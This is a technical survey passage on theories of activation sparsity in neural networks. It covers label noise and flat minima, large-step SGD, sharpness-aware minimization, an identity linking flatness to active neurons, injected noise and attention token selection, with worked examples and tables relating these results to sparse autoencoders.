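Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, whereas practical training takes large, noisy steps. These steps tend to lead to flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the parameters change. In a ReLU network, flatness depends partly on which neurons fire, so several papers propose flatness as a cause of activation sparsity. The mathematics only partly supports this explanation. Noise tends to remove activity that cancels out, which can silence many neurons, but a network with dense activations can be just as flat as one with sparse activations.

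### How label noise leads to flat minima

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies SGD on squared error with fresh random noise added to the label at every step. Suppose a network $f(x;\theta)$ already fits all $n$ training examples. Without the noise, every loss gradient would be zero and the parameters $\theta$ would stop moving. The noise pushes them a short way along the output gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ of the current example at each step, and later steps pull the predictions back, so the parameters keep jittering around the solution. In every direction that affects the predictions, the jitter settles at about the same variance $s^2$, proportional to the step size and to the variance of the label noise.

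A jitter $\delta$ changes the prediction for $x_i$ by about $\nabla f(x_i)^\top \delta$, so the average squared error it causes is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top\delta)^2\big] = s^2 R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

Each step follows the gradient of the loss at the jittered parameters, so on average training also reduces $R$ by drifting along the set of perfect fits. Blanc and colleagues prove that training moves away from a perfect fit whenever a small movement along this set would lower $R$ by an amount proportional to the distance moved. The drift is slow because its speed is proportional to the square of the step size.

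The smallest example is a model with two parameters, $f = uv$, and a target of 1. Every point on the curve $uv = 1$ fits perfectly, but the squared gradient of $f$, $u^2 + v^2$, varies along it. It is 4.25 at $(2, 0.5)$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $(1, 1)$. Parameter jitter of a given size therefore changes the prediction more at $(2, 0.5)$ than at $(1, 1)$, so label noise moves the parameters toward $(1, 1)$.

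$R$ is also a standard measure of flatness. For the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at a perfect fit is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top$. Its trace is $R$, so label noise leads training toward flatter minima.

### Four ReLU networks with the same predictions

Consider again a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_j d_j\, a_j(x)$, where $a_j(x) = \max(0, k_j^\top x)$ and the output weights $d_j$ are now single numbers. The derivative with respect to $d_j$ is $a_j(x)$. The derivative with respect to $k_j$ is $d_j x$ if the neuron fires and zero otherwise. The squared gradient is therefore

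$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 = \sum_{j \text{ fires on } x} \Big( a_j(x)^2 + d_j^2\,\|x\|_2^2 \Big).$$

Silent neurons add nothing to this sum, which seems to favor networks in which few neurons fire. But the neurons that fire have to produce the whole output, so each has to contribute more when there are fewer of them.

Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with target 1. All the networks in the table fit this data. The last column is the sum of the squared gradients for the two inputs.

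| Network | Incoming weights | Output weights | Neurons active per input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared neuron | $(1,1)$ | $1$ | 1 of 1 | 4 |
| Two specialists | $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ | $1$ and $1$ | 1 of 2 | 4 |
| Two copies | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ twice | $1/\sqrt2$ each | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| Shared neuron plus a cancelling pair | $(1,1)$ three times | $1$, $1$ and $-1$ | 3 of 3 | 12 |

The shared neuron has an activation of 1 and adds $1 + 1 = 2$ on each input. A specialist adds 2 on its own input and nothing on the other. Each copy has an activation of $1/\sqrt2$ and adds $\frac12 + \frac12 = 1$ per input. The cancelling pair adds 4 per input without changing the prediction.

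Let $c_j = d_j\, a_j(x)$ be the contribution of neuron $j$ to the output. The sum of two squares is at least twice their product, so

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 2\|x\|_2 \sum_j |c_j| \;\ge\; 2\|x\|_2\, |f(x)|.$$

In the example, the lowest possible total is 4. The sum $\sum_j |c_j|$ is an $\ell_1$ norm, but when all the contributions have the same sign, it equals the size of the output regardless of how many neurons contribute. The same tie occurred with the equation $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$. Label noise therefore removes contributions that cancel but does not favor two specialists over two copies.

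Unequal targets can make some dense networks worse, but not all. With targets of 1 and 3, a single shared neuron has a total of at least 8.9, while two specialists can have a total as low as 8. A network can also reach 8 with a shared neuron that outputs 1 on both inputs and a specialist that adds 2 on the second, although it then has two neurons active on the second input, one more than necessary.

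The same firing pattern can also occur at very different levels of flatness. If the shared neuron has incoming weights $(10, 10)$ and an output weight of 0.1, the network makes the same predictions and the neuron fires on the same inputs, but the total rises from 4 to about 200.

The tie between sharing the output and concentrating it is specific to ReLU. Blanc and colleagues derive the corresponding formulas for the smooth activation functions tanh and logistic, with a single training example. The table applies these formulas to an output of 1 and an input of length 1, with each neuron's weights at their best values.

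| Neurons sharing the output equally | ReLU | tanh | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.10 |

With tanh, the squared gradient is lowest when a single neuron is active, whereas with the logistic function it is lowest when many are. The tanh result doesn't match practice, since *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* notes that Li and colleagues found that tanh hinders activation sparsity. A single training example also can't show whether different inputs would activate different neurons.

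Blanc and colleagues also prove a result for ReLU networks that take a single number as input. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces, and each neuron adds one bend, upward or downward depending on the sign of its output weight. If the graph has an upward and a downward bend that the data do not require, a small change to the network can reduce both neurons' activations without changing any prediction on the training data. Label noise should therefore produce a curve that switches between bending upward and downward as rarely as the data allow. In an experiment with 12 points, ten runs with label noise ended at simple curves of this kind, while five runs without it gave curves that depended heavily on the starting weights.

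This result concerns the shape of the function, not the number of active neurons. For example, a neuron whose bend lies to the left of all the data can fire on every input.

### Large steps as a source of noise

In standard training, choosing examples at random has an effect similar to adding noise to the labels. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) shows that SGD takes the same steps as full-batch gradient descent with suitably perturbed labels. Suppose two examples have errors of 0.3 and $-0.1$. If SGD picks the first, it uses the gradient $0.3\,\nabla f(x_1)$. Full-batch gradient descent averages over both examples, so it would take the same step if the labels shifted to make the errors 0.6 and 0. These shifts average to zero over the random choice of example.

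The shifts are proportional to the errors, so the noise disappears as the network fits the data. Large steps can prevent this by keeping the loss high. For example, if the model $f = \theta^2$ has a target of 1 and is trained with the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\theta(1 - \theta^2)$ and $\eta = 1.2$, $\theta$ ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, and the prediction alternates between 0.53 and 1.30. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a certain range of step sizes, the loss also stays away from zero when the inputs are random. They call this loss stabilization. In their experiments, SGD stays at a high loss for a long time and fits the data only after the step size drops.

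During the high-loss phase, the noise can shrink parameters that aren't needed to fit the data. If we repeatedly multiply a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average stays the same, but its typical value shrinks by about 13% per step and is below a millionth of the original after 100 steps. Noise in a diagonal linear network has a similar multiplicative form, and earlier work proved that this noise drives unneeded weights toward zero.

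### The conjecture about ReLU features

Andriushchenko and colleagues extend this argument to other networks using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. It has one row per training example and one column per parameter. They conjecture that the noise tends to minimize the $\ell_2$ norms of the columns, while fitting the data keeps some columns from becoming zero.

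In a diagonal network, shrinking these columns means setting weights to zero, which is parameter sparsity. In a ReLU network, a neuron's columns have zero entries for the training examples on which it is inactive. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that the noise should therefore lead to neurons that activate on few training examples. They present this step as a conjecture and leave its proof to future work.

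The columns can also shrink in other ways. For example, reducing a neuron's output weight shrinks the columns of its incoming weights without changing when the neuron fires. The closest equivalent of a zero weight is an unused neuron, because a neuron that fires on even one example can still have nonzero columns. In the example with targets of 1, the shared neuron has three nonzero columns and the two specialists have four in total. A preference for few nonzero columns would therefore select the network with the single shared neuron, which fires on every example.

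Adam's bias favors the same network. As described earlier, Li, Wen and Lyu found that with label noise Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along the parameter axes. At a perfect fit, this sum is proportional to the sum of the column norms, which is 3.4 for the shared neuron, 4 for the two specialists and 4.8 for the two copies. If the result carries over to ReLU networks, Adam's bias would favor using fewer neurons here but not making them more selective.

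### What the experiments measured

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the conjecture by measuring a "feature sparsity coefficient", the average share of a layer's activations that are nonzero and distinct. Neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. A coefficient of 100% means that every activation is nonzero and no neurons are near-duplicates.

A low share of active neurons can come from unused neurons as well as selective ones. This coefficient can also be low because many neurons are near-copies of each other. If a layer has 100 neurons that fire on every input but form 15 groups of near-copies, the coefficient is 15%, even though no activation is zero.

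In their clearest case, they trained a network of 100 ReLU neurons on a one-dimensional task with 12 points from Blanc and colleagues. They raised the step size gradually, then lowered it after either 2% or 50% of training. When they waited until 50%, which kept the loss high for longer, the network learned a simpler curve with fewer bends, and the coefficient fell substantially. The rank of the Jacobian also fell, which they attribute to zero activations rather than zero weights. Even larger steps simplified the network so much that it could no longer fit all the points.

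The absence of zero weights is unsurprising, because a neuron that never activates on the training data keeps whatever weights it has, just as the unused feature in the first section's table does.

The same pattern appeared in larger networks. In a student network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on 50 examples labeled by a network with two neurons per layer, the coefficient fell in both layers. The experiments also included DenseNets, a type of deep convolutional network, trained on three image datasets without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. In their last block, the coefficient was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. Large steps also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the test error fell from about 60% to 35% in the simpler of two training setups. The experiments did not establish whether sparser features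 caused the improvement.

There is good evidence that noise matters in the smaller models. When the researchers simulated training without the noise term, neither the rank nor the coefficient fell. With the term included, the simulation roughly matched SGD. They couldn't run this test on the DenseNets because calculating the Jacobian at every step took too much compute.

These experiments show that large, noisy steps produce simpler representations. But for the DenseNets, we can't tell from the coefficient alone how much of the drop came from inactive neurons and how much from neurons that nearly duplicate others. In a two-layer example, neurons clustered around a few directions during training with large steps, which lowers the coefficient even if no activations are zero.

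### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds flat minima more directly. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. To first order, this minimizes $\ell + \rho\|\nabla \ell\|_2$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the current example.

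Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, work out the effect on a two-layer ReLU network. For squared error, $\|\nabla\ell\|_2$ is the size of the error $|r|$ times $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, apart from a constant. Differentiating the formula for the squared gradient gives an extra term in the update of $k_j$. With step size $\eta$, this term lowers the neuron's weighted sum $k_j^\top x$ by

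$$\eta\,\rho\,|r|\;\frac{a_j(x)\,\|x\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

Because the reduction is proportional to the activation, small steps on a single input shrink the activation toward zero but don't push the sum below zero. When two inputs overlap, however, a step that lowers the sum on one also lowers it on the other, and can push it below zero there. Suppose a neuron's sum is 0.05 on one input and 1 on another, and the inputs have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8. If a step lowers the larger sum by 0.10, it lowers the smaller one by 0.08, to $-0.03$, and the neuron becomes silent on the first input.

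In an experiment with 100 neurons and 20 training examples, only 10 neurons fired on at least one example under the strongest SAM setting. Four dimensions captured almost all the variance of the features, compared with 19 under standard training. The norm of the weights grew with $\rho$, whereas weight decay shrinks it, so SAM silenced the neurons without shrinking their weights to zero.

The 90 silent neurons are unused, so by the previous section's bound, at most 10 neurons can be active on any training example. Andriushchenko and colleagues also point out that sparse activations need not have low rank. If each input activates only its own neuron, the table of activations is very sparse but has full rank.

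The effect was weaker in deeper networks. With SAM, 77% of neurons in the last block of an image classifier were active on at least one training example, compared with 100% without it. A neuron counted as active if it reached 5% of the largest value in the layer. In a vision transformer, SAM reduced the rank of the features but not the number of active neurons, and the lower rank came mainly from the attention layers. The residual stream was also not sparse along its coordinate axes.

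### Flat solutions with rarely active neurons

Flat solutions can contain highly selective neurons. The measure $R$ averages over the training inputs, so a neuron that fires on only one of $n$ inputs adds $1/n$ of its squared gradient on that input. Such a neuron can therefore have large weights without making the solution much sharper.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) found that training with gradient descent and a large step size $\eta$ produced neurons that had large weights but fired on very few inputs. The paper calls this "neural shattering", and the resulting network predicted poorly. Large steps favor flat solutions even without noise, because gradient descent is unstable around a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. In high dimensions, there is usually a direction in which only a few data points lie beyond a neuron's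 threshold. The paper proves that flatness still limits the error on new data, but that the guarantee weakens exponentially as the input dimension grows.

Sparse activations accompany flatness here, but this gives little support to the premise of SAEs, because a neuron that isolates a few training points need not correspond to any property those points share.

### An identity between flatness and active neurons

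Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, relate flatness to the number of active neurons in deep networks. They consider classification with the loss $\ell = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

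Taking the trace and averaging over the training examples, we get

$$F := \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\nabla^2\ell\big) + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 p)}{p}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the usual measure of flatness. Peng and colleagues treat the second as another measure of flatness and call the sum "augmented flatness". Despite the name, a larger $F$ means a sharper solution.

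The next step is to apply this to the incoming weights $K$ of one ReLU layer. Let $x$ be the layer's input and $g_j = \partial\ell/\partial a_j$ the gradient with respect to the activation of neuron $j$. Only neurons that fire have a gradient with respect to their incoming weights, so

$$\|\nabla_K \ell\|_2^2 = \|x\|_2^2 \sum_{j \text{ fires on } x} g_j^2.$$

Let $G$ be the mean of $\|x\|_2^2\, g_j^2$ over all pairs of an input and a neuron that fires on it. The average of the sum is then the average number of terms times $G$, which gives

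$$\text{average number of active neurons} = \frac{F_K}{G},$$

where $F_K$ is the augmented flatness with respect to $K$.

For example, take two inputs of length 1. Two neurons fire on the first, with gradients of 0.2 and 0.4, and one fires on the second, with a gradient of 0.4. The squared gradients are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. They sum to 0.36, or 0.18 per input, and their mean is 0.12. The ratio of 0.18 to 0.12 is 1.5, which is the average number of active neurons per input.

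The equation is an identity, so it holds at every stage of training, for both sparse and dense networks, as long as some gradients are nonzero. Halving every gradient divides both $F_K$ and $G$ by four, which makes the solution flatter by this measure but doesn't change the number of active neurons. A low $F_K$ therefore implies sparse activations only if $G$ does not fall with it.

In a transformer, many tokens pass through the same weights, and their gradients can partly cancel. Peng and colleagues therefore apply the identity to a modified network in which every token has its own copy of the weights. The numerator measures the flatness of this modified network, not the trained one, although they connect it to robustness against noise in the hidden features.

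They measured both quantities while training vision transformers with ReLU on two image datasets. $F_K$ rose during training, especially at the start, so by this measure the solutions became sharper. The activations still became sparser because $G$ rose faster. Late in training on ImageNet, the activations became denser again. The researchers suspect that the scale factors in the normalization layers had shrunk the inputs $x$, which slowed the growth of $G$.

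These measurements don't fit the simple explanation that a network becomes sparser because it becomes flatter. Pressure toward flatness could still have kept $F_K$ from rising even more. Peng and colleagues suggest that training has already minimized the other factors that affect flatness, so it can reduce $F_K$ further only by silencing neurons. They call this a sketchy conjecture and say that no theory yet explains how the measured quantities behave.

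The 2023 version of *A Theoretical Explanation* tried to rule out three ways, other than sparse gradients, that a network could become robust to small changes: small inputs, small weight matrices, and gradients that avoid the directions a matrix amplifies most. It excludes small inputs by assuming normalization layers, and small matrices by citing the observation that weights grow during training. To exclude the third, it relies on measurements in which most nonzero eigenvalues of the relevant matrix differed by a factor of at most 100. The conclusion for transformers also requires training with added perturbations, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units. Each step is plausible, but the argument depends on its empirical assumptions.

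Peng and colleagues also used the identity to make networks sparser. They kept the normalization factors at 1 or above to raise $G$, and added trainable biases to each token to increase the gradient noise. They also replaced ReLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and gets steeper as positive inputs grow. They trained each model only once. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the share of nonzero activations on test images fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, while accuracy dropped from 77.4% to 76.8%. In T5-Base, the share fell from 29.9% to 18.0%, and the test loss improved slightly.

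Keeping the normalization factors high made the vision transformer sparser at least partly by raising the denominator, $G$. $F_K$ remained similar, so the network did not become much flatter. The modified networks were also sparser on training data than on test data. In T5-Base, 15.3% of activations were nonzero during training and 18.0% during testing. The identity applies only to the inputs used to compute the averages.

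### Zero derivatives instead of zero activations

For other activation functions, the gradient with respect to $k_j$ contains the slope of the function at $k_j^\top x$. The identity then counts neurons with a nonzero slope. For ReLU, these are the active neurons, because the slope is 0 where the output is 0 and 1 where the output is positive.

To separate the count of zero slopes from the count of zero activations, Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch at a nonzero height. In one version, the output is 1.6 along the flat stretch and reaches zero only at an input of about $-1.05$. They trained vision transformers with four such functions, whose flat stretches lay at different positions and heights. The inputs to the functions gathered on the flat stretch. If training favored small activations, they should have gathered near the point where the output is zero.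 In most layers, at least 70% of the slopes were zero, and at least 70% of the activations were nonzero.

So training left few neurons responsive to small changes in their inputs, wherever the flat stretch lay. This undermines explanations in which training simply pushes activations toward zero. But the activations are still sparse in one sense, because subtracting the height of the flat stretch from every output makes most of them zero, and the next layer's bias can make up for the subtraction. An SAE trained on these activations could do the same with its decoder bias.

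Most current language models use smoother activation functions, which have no wide range where the slope is exactly zero, so neither count has a natural cutoff. The identity as derived here also assumes that each neuron has a single set of incoming weights, which isn't true of gated neurons.

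## Initialization, injected noise, attention and sparse data as causes of sparse activations

Flatness is only one proposed cause of sparse activations. Random initial weights tend to make neurons less active at the start of training, and noise added to a network can do so throughout training. Attention layers learn to concentrate on a few tokens of each input. When each input contains only a few features, training can produce neurons that each respond to a single feature.

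| Cause | What becomes sparse | Assumes sparse features in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | Activations of neurons | No |
| Injected noise | Activations of neurons | No |
| Softmax attention | Weights on tokens | No |
| Data built from few features | Activations of neurons aligned with features | Yes |

Only the results on sparse data concern feature directions, which SAEs are used to find, and those results start from the assumption that each input contains few features.

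### The first gradient step

The share of nonzero activations in T5 started at about 50% because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. It fell to 2.7% early in training and then stayed fairly stable. Individual layers ended between 1.1% and 12.0%. Li and colleagues proved a theorem about the first gradient step to explain the drop.

Suppose a network's output is $av$, where $a$ is the activation of its single neuron and $v$ is the neuron's output weight, and the correct output is 1. If $v$ is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, the loss $\frac12(av - 1)^2$ averages $\frac12(a^2 + 1)$, which is lowest at $a = 0$. An untrained neuron pushes the output the wrong way as often as the right way, so on average the loss falls when the neuron contributes less.

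The general argument is similar. Let the output be $f = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the vector of neuron $j$'s output weights, and let $y$ be the correct output. For the loss $\ell = \frac12\|f - y\|_2^2$ and an active neuron $i$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i} = v_i^\top(f - y) = a_i\|v_i\|_2^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, v_i^\top v_j - v_i^\top y.$$

Before training, the output weights have mean zero, are uncorrelated between neurons, and do not depend on $y$. The last two terms therefore average to zero. The remaining term is positive, so gradient descent lowers every positive activation on average. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

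The proof covers only the first training step, and only a ReLU layer that feeds directly into a final linear layer. That step adjusts the output weights to fit the correct outputs, so the weights are no longer independent of those outputs. In the example, once $v$ is known to be 1, the loss is lowest at $a = 1$.

The theorem also doesn't show that any activation reaches zero. As with SAM, the average reduction is proportional to the activation, so with small steps, zeros appear only because inputs share weights. Suppose the neuron computes $a(x) = \max(0, k^\top x + b)$. Averaged over the random output weights, the first step equals a step that reduces the mean of $a(x)^2$. If the inputs are standard normal, $k$ has length 1 and $b$ is 0, the neuron fires on half the inputs. A step that halves $k$ also lowers $b$ to about $-0.4$, and the neuron then fires on only 21% of inputs. Without a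 bias, the step would shorten $k$ without changing its direction, so the neuron would still fire on half the inputs. A nonzero mean in the inputs can have the same effect as a bias.

Li and colleagues observed a shift like this in BERT, another language model. The mean of the sums entering its ReLUs started at zero and soon became negative. They also added an explicit $\ell_2$ penalty on the activations of a vision transformer. At the strongest setting, the share of nonzero activations fell from 5.67% to 3.08%, while accuracy dropped only from 74.85% to 74.49%. So although an $\ell_2$ penalty never favors exact zeros on a single input, it can produce them when many inputs share the same weights.

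### Random labels and random images

To test whether sparsity comes from the data, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a dataset of 14 million labeled images. With the original data, 6.3% of activations were nonzero. The table compares the altered versions with this baseline.

| Training data | Early layers | Later layers | Highest share of nonzero activations |
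|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | Sparser | Denser | Below 10% |
| Random pixels, original labels | Sparser | Last few denser | Below 10% |
| New random pixels and labels at every step | Sparser | Middle layers much denser | Between 10% and 20% |

Replacing only half or 70% of the labels made the activations sparser than the original labels did. The data affect the amount of sparsity, but in every version the share of nonzero activations ended far below the initial 50%. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the sparsity comes from the training process.

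Sparse activations alone are not evidence that a network has learned meaningful features that are each present in few inputs. A network trained on random pixels has sparse activations too, even though random pixels contain no objects or textures for a neuron to detect.

Training on unlimited random data makes activations sparse for a simple reason, at least in small networks. There is nothing to learn, so the best prediction ignores the image, and any activity that varies with the image only adds error. Each new label is independent of the current weights, so one condition of the theorem holds throughout training. In two-layer networks trained on such data, the share of nonzero activations fell to almost zero. The denser middle layers of the vision transformer fit this explanation less well.

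A fixed set of random images is different because a large enough network can memorize it. Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 32 to 131,072 neurons on such a set. The share of nonzero activations was highest near the width at which the network could just fit the labels, and lower in narrower and wider networks. Larger learning rates produced sparser activations, as in the experiments on flatness.

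In ResNets, a type of convolutional network, Adam produced sparser activations than SGD in the inner layers of each block. One would not expect this from Adam's bias toward a small $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### Measurements in newer language models

Some recent language models use the square of ReLU, $\max(0, z)^2$, which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the share of zero activations in two of these models, with the aim of saving memory during training. In Modded-NanoGPT, which has 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% over training. In Nemotron-H, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text.

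Such averages don't distinguish selective neurons from unused ones. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) studied a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fired on each token and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first count by the second gives the average firing frequency of the neurons in use, shown in the last column.

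| Layer | Active per token | Active at least once | Average firing frequency of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The first and last layers have similar numbers of active neurons per token. But in the first layer most neurons are unused and the rest fire often, while in the last layer nearly all neurons are used and each fires rarely. Only the last layer's sparsity resembles the premise of SAEs.

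A neuron that is silent for 8,192 tokens might still fire on rarer text. To test whether such neurons matter, Wild and Anderson waited until 50,000 of a million training steps had passed, then permanently switched off every neuron that was silent in one batch, about 30% of the total. This had no measurable effect on the model's accuracy over the rest of training. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse.

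The first gradient step cannot account for these unused neurons. In the first training batch, 97% of the neurons in layer 1 fired at least once. Few neurons dropped out during the first 8,000 steps, but many did soon afterwards. The peak learning rate also affected the share of first-layer neurons in use, which was 37% at a rate of 0.001, 13% at 0.003 and 20% at 0.005.

Wild and Anderson trained a second model with only as many neurons in each layer as an earlier model had used. It performed worse and again left a similar share of each layer unused. Its first layer used 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons. The earlier model's unused neurons were therefore not simply spare capacity.

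Szatkowski and colleagues found that, in models without exactly zero activations, the share of activations a model can do without tends to grow with its size. The larger Gemma 3 models could also do without more activations after being trained to follow instructions, so training after the initial phase can change how many activations a model needs.

### Noise added to hidden activations

*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) shows how noise inside a network can act like a penalty on its activations. It considers an autoencoder whose linear decoder reconstructs the input as $\sum_i h_i w_i$ from hidden activations $h_i$. If independent noise gives each $h_i$ a variance $V_i$, it adds $\sum_i V_i\|w_i\|_2^2$ to the average squared error. The form of this penalty depends on how $V_i$ changes with $h_i$.

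| Noise | Variance of $h_i$ | Added penalty | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of fixed size | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2\sum_i \|w_i\|_2^2$ | Weight decay |
| Noise that grows with the activation | $h_i$ | $\sum_i h_i\|w_i\|_2^2$ | $\ell_1$ penalty on activations |
| Dropout that keeps each activation with probability $p$ | $p(1-p)h_i^2$ | $p(1-p)\sum_i h_i^2\|w_i\|_2^2$ | $\ell_2$ penalty on activations |

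Noise whose variance equals the activation, which neuroscientists observe in the cortex, thus produces the same kind of penalty as a standard SAE's. Unlike an SAE, this autoencoder doesn't fix the lengths of its decoder directions, so it can lower the penalty by enlarging $h_i$ and shrinking $w_i$.

Poole and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU neurons. All three kinds of noise made activations in both layers sparser, both across the neurons for one input and across the inputs for one neuron. Fixed-size Gaussian noise gave the sparsest second layer, even though its penalty in the autoencoder is only a form of weight decay. The formulas assume a linear decoder, so they don't describe how noise from one hidden layer passes through the next layer's ReLU.

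### Noise added to the inputs

*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) added Gaussian noise to a network's inputs and trained it to reconstruct the original inputs. An inactive ReLU neuron can block noise that an active one would pass on. The table shows how much a neuron's activation changes when the noise in its sum before the ReLU has a standard deviation of 1.

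| Sum without noise | Average change in activation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $-1$ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The average change is largest near the threshold, where the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise but keeps the positive half. The squared change is much smaller for negative sums than for positive ones. Noise therefore favors neurons that are clearly off on most inputs and clearly on when they help reconstruct the input. Bricken and colleagues also find that two neurons with similar incoming weights pick up the same noise, so their errors add up. This favors neurons that respond to different parts of the input.

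However, the loss does not measure how many neurons are active. Splitting one neuron into ten weaker copies leaves the loss unchanged at every noise level, just as it leaves the $\ell_2$ norm of the parameters unchanged. Whether training finds a sparse version of a function must therefore also depend on the starting weights and the optimizer.

In experiments by Bricken and colleagues, more noise usually led to sparser activations. They trained a layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons on embeddings of CIFAR-10 images. The biases settled near a common negative value and the incoming weight vectors near a common length. As a result, about the same number of neurons fired on every image, much as in a TopK SAE. Every neuron was in use when the network first reached this state. When the researchers trained on raw pixels, many neurons became edge detectors like those that sparse coding produces. The activations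 stayed sparse after the researchers gradually removed the noise.

Adding noise before each feed-forward layer, then removing it after 200,000 steps, also made activations sparser in a small GPT-2 language model with three blocks. With one of the stronger noise levels, 6%, 2% and 13% of neurons in the three layers were active, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise. The model had no unused neurons, and its performance was not significantly worse.

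There were exceptions. When a network was trained on the CIFAR-10 embeddings using SGD with a low learning rate and large batches, about half the neurons were active. In AlexNet, a convolutional network, activity was lower because some neurons were unused, and accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%. A three-layer network also became sparse through unused neurons, but changing the optimizer prevented this. With noise added only at a deeper layer, training enlarged the weights before that layer, which reduced the effect of the noise. The penalty on hidden activations has the same loophole.

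When input noise is very small, its effect simplifies to a penalty proportional to the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Bricken and colleagues corrected an error in Poole and colleagues' version of this formula, and report that training with the penalty instead of noise does not produce sparse activations. The sparsity therefore seems to depend on noise large enough to push neurons across their thresholds.

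Developers don't usually add Gaussian noise to a language model's inputs, so these experiments show one way to produce sparsity but don't explain why ordinary models have sparse activations. Dropout is a more common source of noise. Li and colleagues trained T5 with a dropout rate of 0.1, which may have contributed to its sparse activations.

### Attention that selects one token

An attention layer combines information from different tokens by taking a weighted average of their vectors. In a simple version, each token $t$ has a key vector $k_t$, and a trained query vector $q$ determines its weight:

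$$s_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u)}.$$

This formula, the softmax, gives every token a positive weight. But if one token is most useful for the task, training can keep lowering the loss by making $q$ longer, which moves more weight to that token. As in classification with a linear model, the length of $q$ can grow without limit, so the theorems describe only its direction.

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) relates this direction to a max-margin problem. If $\alpha$ is the selected token in each training input, the problem is to find the shortest $q$, in $\ell_2$ norm, that satisfies

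$$q^\top(k_\alpha - k_t) \ge 1$$

for every other token $t$ in the same input. The selected token may differ from input to input, but one $q$ has to separate all of them from their competitors.

For example, suppose the selected token has the key $(1, 0)$ and two other tokens have the keys $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The shortest solution is $q = (0.5, -0.5)$, which gives the selected token 58% of the weight. If training makes $q$ five times as long, this share rises to 98.7%, and if it makes $q$ ten times as long, to 99.99%.

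The outcome depends on the data and the starting point. Gradient descent may select a token that is better than its closest competitors but not the best in the input. The paper also describes cases in which $q$ grows without limit and the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, but the direction of $q$ doesn't match the locally or globally best max-margin solution. If several tokens are equally useful, a modified version of the max-margin problem applies.

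*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) extends the result to a family of training algorithms. The direction of their solution minimizes an $\ell_p$ norm instead of the $\ell_2$ norm, where $p$ depends on the algorithm. A $p$ close to 1 favors a query vector with only a few large entries, which is approximate parameter sparsity. The attention weights can concentrate on one token for any $p$, so sparse attention does not require sparse parameters here either.

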